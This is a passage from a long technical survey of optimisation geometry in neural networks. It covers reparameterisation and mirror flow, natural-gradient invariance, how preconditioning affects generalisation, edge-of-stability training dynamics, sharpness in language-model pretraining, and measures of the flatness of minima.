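In the classical network (γ′ = 0), the overlap m is zero up to β = 1 and then rises smoothly, reaching about 0.5 at β = 1.1. With γ′ = −1.2, m jumps from 0 to about 0.98 as β passes 1. If β then falls, the memory persists until β is about 0.84, where m drops from about 0.87 to 0. Between 0.84 and 1, the network can stay in either state, depending on its history. Expanding the equations for small m shows that this behaviour begins when γ′ falls below −2/3.

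Curvature also affects how many patterns the network can store. Aguilera and colleagues calculated that a negative γ′ lets the network retrieve memories with more patterns stored per neuron. A positive γ′ lowers this capacity but makes retrieval more reliable, because it shrinks the range of conditions in which spurious states are more probable than the stored memories.

They checked these predictions on up to 100 images from the standard CIFAR-100 dataset, each converted to 3,072 binary values. Capacity again rose with negative γ′ and fell with positive γ′. But they selected images with low correlations and started the network at the stored pattern, so the test measured whether memories were stable, not whether the network could recover them from damaged versions.

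Dense associative memories, which also have higher-order interactions, have much larger capacities. They strengthen the pull of each pattern separately, so retrieving one pattern weakens its competitors, whereas a curved network changes one temperature for all the patterns at once.

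## How does the choice of coordinates change the path of training?

Unless a network is wide enough to be nearly linear in its weights, its kernel changes during training, and how it changes depends on the coordinates. Two parameterisations can start from the same function and train on the same data but still follow different paths, because gradient descent measures the length of a step in the weights rather than in the function they compute. If many functions fit the training data equally well, the path also determines which one training reaches.

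### Steepest descent under a metric

The steepest direction is the one in which the loss falls most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one defines length. Suppose a small step d has squared length dᵀMd, where M is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. The loss changes by about ∇L·d, where ∇L is the gradient. Minimising this change at a fixed length requires ∇L + 2μMd = 0 for some positive number μ, so the best step points along

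−M⁻¹∇L.

Ordinary gradient descent sets M to the identity matrix, the Euclidean metric on the weights. Amari's natural gradient uses the Fisher matrix F instead. To second order, ½dᵀFd is the KL divergence between the network's old and new output distributions, so the natural gradient lowers the loss most for a given change in the output distribution.

Changing a parameter's units changes the steps that gradient descent takes. Suppose we replace the slope w with ψ = 10w. The derivative of the loss with respect to ψ is a tenth as large, and one unit of ψ equals a tenth of a unit of w, so the same learning rate now changes w by a hundredth as much. The Fisher information is also a hundredth as large, so dividing the gradient by it gives the same step in w whether we train w or ψ.

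A change of coordinates that stretches some directions more than others alters the direction of gradient descent as well as its speed. Transtrum and colleagues report that in models with ten or more parameters, the region of low loss is often a canyon a thousand times as long as it is wide, and gradient descent zigzags along the bottom.

### The two-weight network again

Take the network abx with true slope 1, so that the loss is ½(w − 1)² with w = ab, plus a constant. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow:

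da/dt = −b(w − 1) and db/dt = −a(w − 1).

The squares a² and b² change at the same rate, so D = a² − b² stays constant. The slope follows

dw/dt = −(a² + b²)(w − 1) = −√(D² + 4w²)·(w − 1),

because (a² + b²)² = D² + 4a²b². At w = 0.5, the slope moves a hundred times as fast with weights (10, 0.05) as with two equal weights of 0.71.

The natural gradient removes this dependence. The Fisher matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b², in the direction (b, a), and the loss gradient lies along the same direction. Multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalue and ignores the null direction, therefore divides it by a² + b². This gives dw/dt = −(w − 1), however the slope is split between a and b.

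Both flows keep D constant, so here they move along the same curve at different speeds. Changing coordinates can also change the curve. With α = log a and β = log b as the parameters, gradient flow keeps the ratio a/b constant instead of D. Starting from (2, 0.1), the flow in a and b ends at (2.06, 0.49), and the flow in the logarithms ends at (4.47, 0.22). Both end points have slope 1, but the sharpness in the original coordinates is 4.5 at the first and 20 at the second.

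### Mirror flow and the choice of solution

The slope's equation is an example of a mirror flow. For a convex function R and a loss ℓ(w), a mirror flow obeys

d/dt R′(w) = −ℓ′(w), or equivalently dw/dt = −ℓ′(w)/R″(w).

In the two-weight network, R″(w) = 1/√(D² + 4w²). If |D| is large compared with w, R″ is nearly constant and R behaves like w². If D is close to zero, R behaves like a multiple of |w|. For the natural gradient on the slope, R = ½w² for every value of D.

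This matters when the data do not determine the answer. Suppose a network has two input features and computes a₁b₁z₁ + a₂b₂z₂, with slopes w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂. There is one training example, with features (1, 2) and label 1, so any slopes with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it exactly. If both pairs of weights start at (c, 0), the network initially outputs zero for every input, whatever the value of c. Gradient flow then gives these slopes:

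| Starting weights for each feature | D | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.190 | 0.405 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.483 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.498 |

With large starting weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.2, 0.4). As the starting weights shrink, the result approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 0.5), which gives the weaker feature no weight. The networks give the same prediction for the training example but different predictions for an input such as (1, 0).

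Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, prove the general result for linear regression with more slopes than examples. If gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow of the slopes and converges to an exact fit, it finds the exact fit with the smallest R. R depends on the parameterisation and the starting weights but not on the data.

Their condition for a mirror flow is that the parameterisation is commuting, which means that moving the weights along the gradient of one slope for some time and then along the gradient of another always leads to the same weights as making the two moves in reverse order. The weights then depend only on the total gradient accumulated for each slope, not on the order in which it arrived. If the gradients of the slopes are also always linearly independent and a technical condition on the flows holds, gradient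 flow on the weights is a mirror flow for any loss. Conversely, every mirror flow comes from gradient flow under some commuting parameterisation.

The network with two features commutes because each slope has its own weights, but most networks do not commute. Two consecutive linear layers compute a matrix product, UVᵀ, and entries in the same row of the product share weights, so the order of their updates matters. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of R describes gradient flow for the related product UUᵀ. They also cite an example in which gradient flow tends toward the lowest-rank solution rather than the one with the smallest sum of singular values, which it reaches in some commuting cases.

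### Other kinds of steepest descent

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) extends the idea to steepest descent under other norms, including sign descent, which moves every weight at the same speed and approximates the optimiser Adam. An index q runs from 2 for gradient flow to 1 for sign descent. In the two-weight network, the conserved quantity becomes λ = |a|^q − |b|^q, and the slope moves at a speed proportional to √(λ² + 4|w|^q).

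This is why sign descent leaves the saddle point at the origin faster than gradient flow. Starting from the weights (0.1, 0), the slope initially changes at a rate of 0.01 under gradient flow and 0.1 under sign descent. Sign descent also has a weaker bias towards sparse solutions, because R grows like |w|^1.5 instead of |w| when λ is near zero.

Jacobs and colleagues also compared optimisers when fine-tuning ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images. With small learning rates, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 19% accuracy and Adam 95%, but SGD reached 94% with a larger, tuned learning rate. These results fit the saddle-point explanation, but SGD with a small learning rate may have needed more steps. The theory also covers only networks in which each slope has its own weights, and for q below 2 it describes how fast training goes but not which solution it reaches.

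The choice of metric can also stop mattering as a network widens. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (Liang and Montúfar, 2024) studies mirror flow applied directly to the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the width grows, the trained network approaches the one that gradient flow finds, for a broad class of functions R, because each weight moves so little that R is effectively quadratic over that distance. If R is rescaled with the width, the choice of R matters again and determines how strongly training penalises sharp bends in the learned function.

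### Any metric can give the same path

People often recommend the natural gradient because its path does not depend on the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that this property is not unique to the Fisher metric.

Gradient descent on a and b uses the squared length da² + db². In the logarithms α = log a and β = log b, the same squared length is a²dα² + b²dβ². Dividing the α and β components of the gradient by a² and b² gives dα/dt = −(b/a)(w − 1), which is how log a changes in the original flow. The path from (2, 0.1) then ends at (2.06, 0.49) in either set of coordinates. The paths differed earlier because gradient descent on α and β used the identity metric, dα² + dβ², instead.

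Standard software applies the chain rule to the gradient but does not transform the metric, so the path of training can depend on the coordinates. The natural gradient avoids this problem because recomputing the Fisher matrix in new coordinates gives the correctly transformed matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues show that some other metrics also transform correctly when recomputed, and they conclude that invariance should not decide the choice of metric.

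The invariance argument weakens the usual case for the natural gradient but does not remove it. Transforming the Euclidean metric along with the coordinates keeps gradient descent on the path it took in the original coordinates, but the choice of those coordinates is still arbitrary. The Fisher metric comes from the output distributions, so it needs no such choice. The invariance argument still does not show whether the change in the output distribution is a useful measure of a step's length.

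When weights are redundant, the Fisher matrix has no inverse, and the pseudo-inverse used in its place depends on Euclidean lengths in the weights. Even so, *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) proves that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change how the network's distribution moves, though the weights may move differently. In the two-weight network, the natural gradient keeps a² − b² constant in the original coordinates and a/b constant in logarithmic coordinates, but the slope w follows dw/dt = −(w − 1) in both.

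This guarantee does not extend to two parameterisations that are not related by such a change of coordinates. For example, at a = b = 0 the Fisher matrix and the gradient are both zero, so the natural gradient leaves the slope at 0. In a network whose only weight is the slope, the slope would keep changing.

### Finite steps and damping

Real optimisers take steps of finite size. A natural gradient step with learning rate η changes the slope of the two-weight network to

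w − η(w − 1) + η²(w − 1)²·w/(a² + b²)².

The last term depends on the individual weights as well as the slope. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.1) both give a slope of 0.25, but one step with η = 1 changes the slope to 1.56 from the first pair and to 1.004 from the second. If the slope is the only weight, the same step changes it to exactly 1. Reducing η to 0.1 makes the last term a hundred times smaller, which is why Kristiadi and colleagues describe the natural gradient's finite steps as invariant only to first order.

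In regression, the natural gradient with a unit step is the Gauss-Newton method. Transtrum and colleagues interpret a Gauss-Newton step as a straight-line approximation, in parameter space, to a geodesic on the model manifold. They modified the Levenberg-Marquardt method, a damped version of Gauss-Newton, to correct for how the geodesic bends in the chosen coordinates. The modified method converged much faster than standard algorithms and found good fits more reliably.

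Damping adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which prevents very large steps in directions with tiny eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, it multiplies the slope's speed by (a² + b²)/(a² + b² + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.33 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.86 at (2.5, 0.1). A very large λ turns the method into ordinary gradient descent with a smaller learning rate. In principle, transforming the damping term along with the rest of the metric would make the flow invariant again, but standard software does not do this.

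### How fast Fisher scoring converges

Statisticians call the natural gradient method with a unit step Fisher scoring. Smyth (1987), in *Curvature and Convergence*, studied how quickly it approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate. With one parameter, each step near the estimate multiplies the remaining error by

1 − (observed information)/(expected information).

With several parameters, the multiplier is a matrix, and its eigenvalue with the largest absolute value sets the eventual rate. The eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates, so reparameterisation cannot change this rate. It can, however, affect the early steps, far from the estimate.

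In Fisher's circle model, this ratio is the quantity R from the earlier discussion of precision, so the multiplier's typical size is R's standard deviation, γ/√n. With a radius of 0.5 and 32 observations, a typical step removes about two thirds of the error. Smyth proves a more general version of this result. Statistical curvature predicts the multiplier's expected squared size before the data are seen, but the actual multiplier depends on the dataset.

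The multiplier is exactly zero for generalised linear models with the canonical link, in which a weighted sum of the inputs is the natural parameter. Examples are logistic regression and a softmax layer with fixed hidden features. Convergence is quadratic for these models, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. The largest multiplier Smyth gives for 18 published regression datasets is 0.26, so near the solution each step removed at least about three quarters of the error.

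In Smyth's simulations, convergence varied considerably between models. Gauss-Newton took at most five iterations to fit a ratio of two polynomials, a nearly linear problem, at every sample size and noise level tested.

Fitting a constant plus two exponentials was much harder. Plain Gauss-Newton would have had little success, so Smyth used a damped version with a limit of 40 iterations. With 32 observations and the highest noise level, the median run hit the limit. A specialised algorithm that uses Prony's parameterisation needed a median of six iterations and at most 11. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reparameterisation, because the algorithms also differed and the damped method had an unusually strict stopping rule.

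### Does preconditioning help or hurt test error?

Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before taking a step. Researchers have disagreed about how it affects performance on new data. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) analysed linear regression with more weights than examples. In this setting, many solutions fit the training data exactly, and the preconditioner determines which one training reaches.

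The answer depends first on which inputs are used to compute the Fisher matrix. If only the training inputs are used, the natural gradient reaches the same solution as gradient descent by a different route. The solution changes only if the matrix represents the whole population of inputs, which in practice requires extra unlabelled data. Suppose the two features in the earlier one-example problem have mean zero and variances 1 and 4 across the population, and are uncorrelated. The natural gradient with the population Fisher matrix then gives slopes of (0.5, 0.25) for any non-zero starting weight c. This is the exact fit with the smallest average squared output across the population.

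Amari and colleagues split the error on new data into variance, caused by noise in the labels, and bias, the error that would remain without label noise.

- **Variance.** The population natural gradient has the lowest variance of any preconditioner in their class. With d weights, n examples and noise variance σ², it approaches σ²·n/(d − n), which equals σ² if there are twice as many weights as examples.
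- **Bias.** Gradient descent does better if the true coefficients are of similar size in all directions. The natural gradient does better if they are concentrated in the directions in which the inputs vary least. The best preconditioner depends on the true coefficients, which are usually unknown.

Natural gradient descent tends to generalise better than gradient descent when the labels are noisy, and worse when the labels are clean and the target is easy. A preconditioner between the two can generalise better than either, and damping is one way to construct one. Stopping early can also favour gradient descent, because it reduces the variance.

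They tested these predictions by training small ReLU networks on the outputs of other networks, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled inputs. As label noise rose, gradient descent and the natural gradient both got worse, but gradient descent got worse faster. The natural gradient also did better than gradient descent when the target was too complex for the trained network or poorly aligned with it. These experiments used full-batch training and squared error, so they do not directly settle the question for large classifiers or language models.

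Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, used the p-th power of the input covariance matrix as the preconditioner. Gradient descent corresponds to p = 0 and many second-order methods to roughly p = −1. A lower p gives more weight to low-variance input directions. On synthetic data, lowering p reduced test error when the signal lay in a low-variance direction and increased it when the signal lay in a high-variance one.

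They then trained networks on handwritten digits with a different faint noise pattern added to each class, so that either the digit or the noise could identify the label. All the optimisers had nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary validation data. Gradient descent was more accurate than the second-order methods on test data where the noise no longer matched the label, but less accurate where the digit no longer matched the label. Ordinary validation accuracy therefore did not show which feature a network relied on.

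Their analysis also qualifies a 2021 result by Wadia and colleagues, who argued that second-order methods can harm generalisation by whitening the inputs. Whitening rescales the inputs to have equal variance in every direction, which discards information about which directions vary most. Yoshida and Nitanda find that this hurts if the signal lies in those directions and helps if they are misleading. In their transfer experiments, features learned with p = −1 worked best on a second task whose signal lay in a different direction.

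Networks trained with Gauss-Newton steps can generalise poorly when each step uses a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (2024) used networks whose structure allows these steps to be computed exactly. Training converged very fast when each step used every training example, but the networks generalised poorly when trained on the full handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 datasets with mini-batches of 1,024 images. The paper suggests that each step overfits its own mini-batch and that the networks learn features weakly. The problem may come from taking undamped steps on small samples, and it does not contradict the advantage that Amari and colleagues found for a Fisher matrix estimated from plentiful data.

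Batch size changes the preconditioner in Adam and similar optimisers. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) points out that these optimisers build the preconditioner from the average outer product of the mini-batch gradient with itself, which is μμᵀ + Σ/B for mean gradient μ, noise covariance Σ and batch size B. The preconditioner therefore mostly measures gradient noise when the batch is small and the mean gradient when it is large, so an optimiser's test results at one batch size may not carry over to another.

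## How does the sharpness of the loss limit the learning rate?

Gradient flow can follow the loss however sharply it curves, but gradient descent takes finite steps. If a step is too large for the curvature, it overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it started.

### The stability limit

Suppose the loss is ½Sx², so its sharpness is S everywhere. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If ηS is between 1 and 2, x changes sign at every step but still shrinks. If ηS is above 2, x changes sign and grows without limit. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

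With several weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic loss whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The largest stable learning rate is 0.1. At 0.09 gradient descent converges, and at 0.11 it converges in the flat direction but diverges in the sharp one.

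Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changes the limit. With momentum 0.9, the largest stable sharpness is 3.8/η for the standard (Polyak) version, almost twice the limit without momentum, but only about 1.36/η for Nesterov's version.

For the two-weight network, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², so the learning rate limit is 2/(a² + b²), which is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only at minima where both weights have magnitudes between about 0.22 and 4.47. With a learning rate above 1, it can't settle at any minimum. If the slope is the only weight, the sharpness is 1 and the limit is 2, so the tighter limits come from the choice of coordinates.

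### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues studied neural networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. They found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, and they called this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then stays at or just above 2/η while the loss jumps up and down but falls over the long run, a regime they named the edge of stability. Until then, a natural explanation for why gradient descent works on neural networks was that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

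One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images. With a learning rate of 0.01, its sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, by a larger amount each time, as the quadratic analysis predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling.

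In another run, they trained at a threshold of 200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the learning rate to raise the threshold to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only at the new threshold. This is good evidence that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down.

Learning rates small enough to avoid the threshold can be impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The learning rate would therefore have to be below about 0.0009 for training to stay stable throughout.

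The sharpness rises less in wider networks, which fits the earlier finding that very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights. It also rises less when the task is easy or the network is shallow. With cross-entropy loss, it usually falls at the end of training, because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become more confident. There is no generally accepted explanation for why the sharpness rises.

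### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why training does not diverge. Suppose the weights are a distance x from a central point along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xS·u + ½x²∇S,

with L, S and their gradients taken at the central point. The middle term produces the oscillation. It changes sign as the weights swing from one side to the other, so it cancels over time. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss and has the same sign on both sides. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness at every step.

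Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, α the rate at which following the loss gradient raises the sharpness, and β the squared length of ∇S. The process then runs in a cycle:

1. While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by 1 + ηy. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, it doubles in about 35 steps.
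3. The change in sharpness per step is η(α − ½βx²), so the sharpness starts to fall when x exceeds √(2α/β).
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue is near this threshold, and it assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it.

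The same effect can be calculated exactly for the two-weight network. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(w − 1)², where w is the slope. Any error in the slope therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which leads to a flatter minimum.

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so the threshold is 20, and training starts at (5, 0.21), near a minimum with sharpness 25. The slope swings by growing amounts, from 1.05 to 0.92, then 1.11, then 0.83. The excess loss rises from about 0.001 to 8.4 after 12 steps. Training then settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8.

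That final sharpness is well below 20, unlike in many larger networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that deep networks often finish just below 2/η, while matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish further below it. They constructed a simple function whose sharpness ends near the threshold and analysed why. In the two-weight network, the loss is constant along the curve of minima, so nothing pushes the sharpness back up after an overshoot.

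### The central flow

Following every swing of the weights is difficult, especially when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, instead modelled the average path. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

The sharpness is observed to stay at 2/η, which requires σ² = 2α/β, the only value at which the upward and downward pushes on the sharpness cancel. With this value, the equation becomes gradient flow without the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary gradient flow. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, a matrix replaces σ² and prevents all of them from rising further.

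The central flow also explains how training makes progress while the loss jumps around. The weights bounce between the walls of a valley, where the loss is higher than at the bottom. For one oscillating direction, the average training loss is the loss at the centre plus σ²/η, where σ is the typical size of the oscillations and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, the bouncing adds 0.25 to the average loss. The loss at the centre never rises, though it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

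A larger learning rate therefore has two effects, since it moves the weights faster but confines them to flatter regions. (Whether those regions generalise better is a separate question.)

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba (a newer type of sequence model), trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 images or a synthetic sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations, whereas gradient flow drifted away.

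They also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With RMSProp, avoiding sharp regions speeds up training. When they removed the curvature penalty from the flow, it moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly.

The central flow has several stated limits:

- Its derivation is informal, so the support for it comes mainly from experiments.
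- It covers only full-batch training, and the original version does not include momentum.
- It is expensive to compute, which restricts tests to small networks and datasets.
- It becomes less accurate at large learning rates, after large spikes, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU.

### Models of the oscillation from 2026

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found a setting in which the central flow is the limit of gradient descent. The loss is g + εh, where g forms a sharp valley, h slopes along its floor, and ε is small. The weights swing across the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the cycles take on the order of 100 steps and the drift 10,000. As ε goes to zero, the cycles become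 negligible and the remaining drift is the central flow.

In Berthier's smallest example, the loss is ½(x + y)x² − ε(x + y). Along the valley floor, where x is zero, the sharpness is y. With a learning rate η of 0.3, y rises to about 6.67, which is 2/η, and fluctuates around that value.

Berthier's derivation matches terms of the same size without bounding the error, so it is a formal calculation and not a proof. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region, which can fail in artificial cases. For instance, if h were −y alone, a run starting at x = 0 would never begin to oscillate, and y would keep rising past the threshold.

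Other models track the oscillation itself. In *Rod Flow* (2026), Regis and Chewi represent two consecutive weight vectors as the ends of a rod and track its midpoint and half-length. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses three equations, for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, and the centre moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. The sharpness therefore settles near 2/η without an explicit constraint.

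| Model | What it tracks | What keeps the sharpness near 2/η | Main work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | The weights | Nothing | One gradient |
| Central flow | The average path and the spread of the oscillations | A constraint | Top eigenvectors and a small optimisation problem |
| Rod Flow | The midpoint and half-length of a rod | Feedback from the oscillation | Gradients at both ends and updates to a low-rank matrix |
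| Edge Flow | The centre, one direction and the size of the oscillation | Feedback from the oscillation | Two gradients and one product of the Hessian with a vector |

At its coarsest setting, Edge Flow needs about three times as much computation as gradient descent. In Marion's tests, it tracked training at least as well as the earlier models and also reproduced the first overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow averages away. But it leaves out some higher-order effects, and its derivation does not apply to a purely quadratic loss. The timing of the overshoot also depends on the assumed initial size of the oscillation.

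Marion also found that the original Rod Flow does not correctly describe the start of the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later corrected an error in Rod Flow and showed how the approaches are related. Rod Flow averages only over the back-and-forth swings, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles in sharpness. Regis and Chewi also derived both kinds of flow for momentum and Adam, which removes one of the central flow's original limitations.

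### Is training forced to the threshold?

These models describe what happens near 2/η, but they do not explain why training gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches this through an exact formula for the change in loss at each step. If d is the step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

−(|d|²/2η)·(2 − ηr).

The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Let E be the sum of the squared step lengths over a whole run. Adding up the formula over the run shows that

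average r = 2/η − 2·(total fall in loss)/E,

where the average gives more weight to longer steps. The loss can only fall by a limited amount, so if E keeps growing, the average curvature must approach 2/η. For example, with η = 0.01 and a total fall in loss of 2, the average is 160 if E is 0.1 and 196 if E is 1.

Litman confirmed this convergence in a small image classifier at four learning rates. The theorem needs few assumptions about the loss and applies from any starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that E becomes large. On the quadratic loss ½Sx² with S below 2/η, for example, the steps shrink quickly, E stays finite and the average r is just S. So long-lasting movement requires curvature near the threshold, but the theorem doesn't explain why neural networks keep moving or why their sharpness rises during the early, stable part of training.

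### Sharpness early in language-model training

Language models train on small samples of a huge dataset, usually with a version of Adam and a learning rate that changes over time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the sharpness of models with 93 and 170 million parameters that used the LLaMA-2 architecture and were trained with AdamW on educational web pages.

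The sharpness was extremely low at the start, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. Zhou and colleagues argue that this explains learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. If the learning rate rises too fast, it exceeds the stability limit while the loss is still sharp.

To test this, they shortened the warm-up to 16 steps. The loss then spiked or stopped falling near the end of the warm-up at every learning rate they tried, and higher rates caused larger spikes. The best warm-up length grew with the peak learning rate, but stopped growing at the highest rate. The spikes also appeared with the Muon optimiser, so they are not specific to AdamW.

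The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Zhou and colleagues' analysis shows that when an optimiser rescales the gradient, its stability depends on the Hessian after the same rescaling, but they plot the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. The fall in sharpness is therefore consistent with their explanation of warm-up, but it does not show that AdamW crossed its stability limit.

### Batch size later in training

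Zhou and colleagues trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Later in training, larger batches reached a lower loss, and smaller batches reached wider basins, in which the loss rose more slowly along a random direction.

They explain this by the noise in the gradient, whose strength τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In their theory, training is most likely to end up in the basin with the lowest value of

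L + ½τ·log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom and H is the Hessian there. The determinant of H is the product of its eigenvalues, so it is smaller in flatter basins. Suppose one basin has a loss of 1.00 and a log determinant of 20, and another has a loss of 1.05 and a log determinant of 10. The sharper basin is more likely if τ is below 0.01, and the flatter one is more likely if τ is above 0.01.

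The theory implies that dividing the learning rate by 16 should have much the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16. In experiments, the two changes gave very similar loss curves, as did dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4. Dividing the learning rate by 4 alone gave a clearly different curve. Starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training reached nearly the same loss as using the largest batch throughout, with about a quarter of the data.

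These experiments support the role of the noise level better than the formula itself. The formula requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive, but in networks with continuous symmetries some eigenvalues at a minimum are zero, which makes the log determinant minus infinity. The theory also assumes an infinitely small learning rate and a run long enough for the probabilities to settle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why loss curves with different batch schedules merge.

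In small networks trained on all the data at once, the sharpness usually starts low and climbs to 2/η, and the learning rate then determines how flat a region training can occupy. In these language models, the sharpness jumped and then fell early in training, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered later. Zhou and colleagues saw the same early fall in a GPT-2 model, with two other optimisers, and in models of up to 530 million parameters. They did not isolate which difference from the small-network experiments causes the fall.

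The two accounts agree more closely about the later phase. Cohen and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that, with mini-batches, larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep the sharpness lower, although it does not level off at 2/η.

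## How can the flatness of a minimum be measured?

The limit of 2/η applies to the Hessian in the optimiser's own coordinates, so raw sharpness is the right quantity for studying training. But it is a poor basis for comparing trained networks, because two weight vectors that compute the same function can have very different Hessians. Researchers have proposed many flatness measures that each fix a different part of this problem.

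### Measures on the raw weights

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, too many to store. But software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients, and these products are enough to calculate the standard measures of flatness.

Lanczos iteration finds the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Restricting the Hessian to the space spanned by these few vectors gives a small matrix, whose largest eigenvalue soon approaches the Hessian's.

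Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of the Hessian H, the sum of its eigenvalues. It draws a random vector v of 1s and −1s and computes vᵀHv, whose average is the trace. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), every entry of the Hessian is 1, so vᵀHv is 4 or 0 with equal probability and averages 2.

Other measures use the loss itself. The average-case version adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and records the mean rise in loss, which at a minimum is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The worst-case version is the largest rise within a distance ρ, which is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. With σ or ρ equal to 0.1, both give a rise of about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). Finding the worst case requires gradient ascent on the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*,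 found that about 20 steps of ascent with automatically chosen step sizes were usually enough.

The oldest way to measure flatness is by the volume of the basin around a minimum. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with almost constant error. The volume of this region can be estimated by moving out from the minimum in random directions until the loss passes a threshold, then averaging the d-th power of the distances, where d is the number of weights. In high dimensions, the few directions with the longest distances dominate that average. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) comes with public code for measuring the volumes of minima on handwritten digits.

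### Rescaling a ReLU layer

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Laurent Dinh and colleagues, 2017) showed that all of these measures can be misleading. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. In a network θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x), replacing θ₁ by αθ₁ and θ₂ by θ₂/α therefore leaves every output unchanged.

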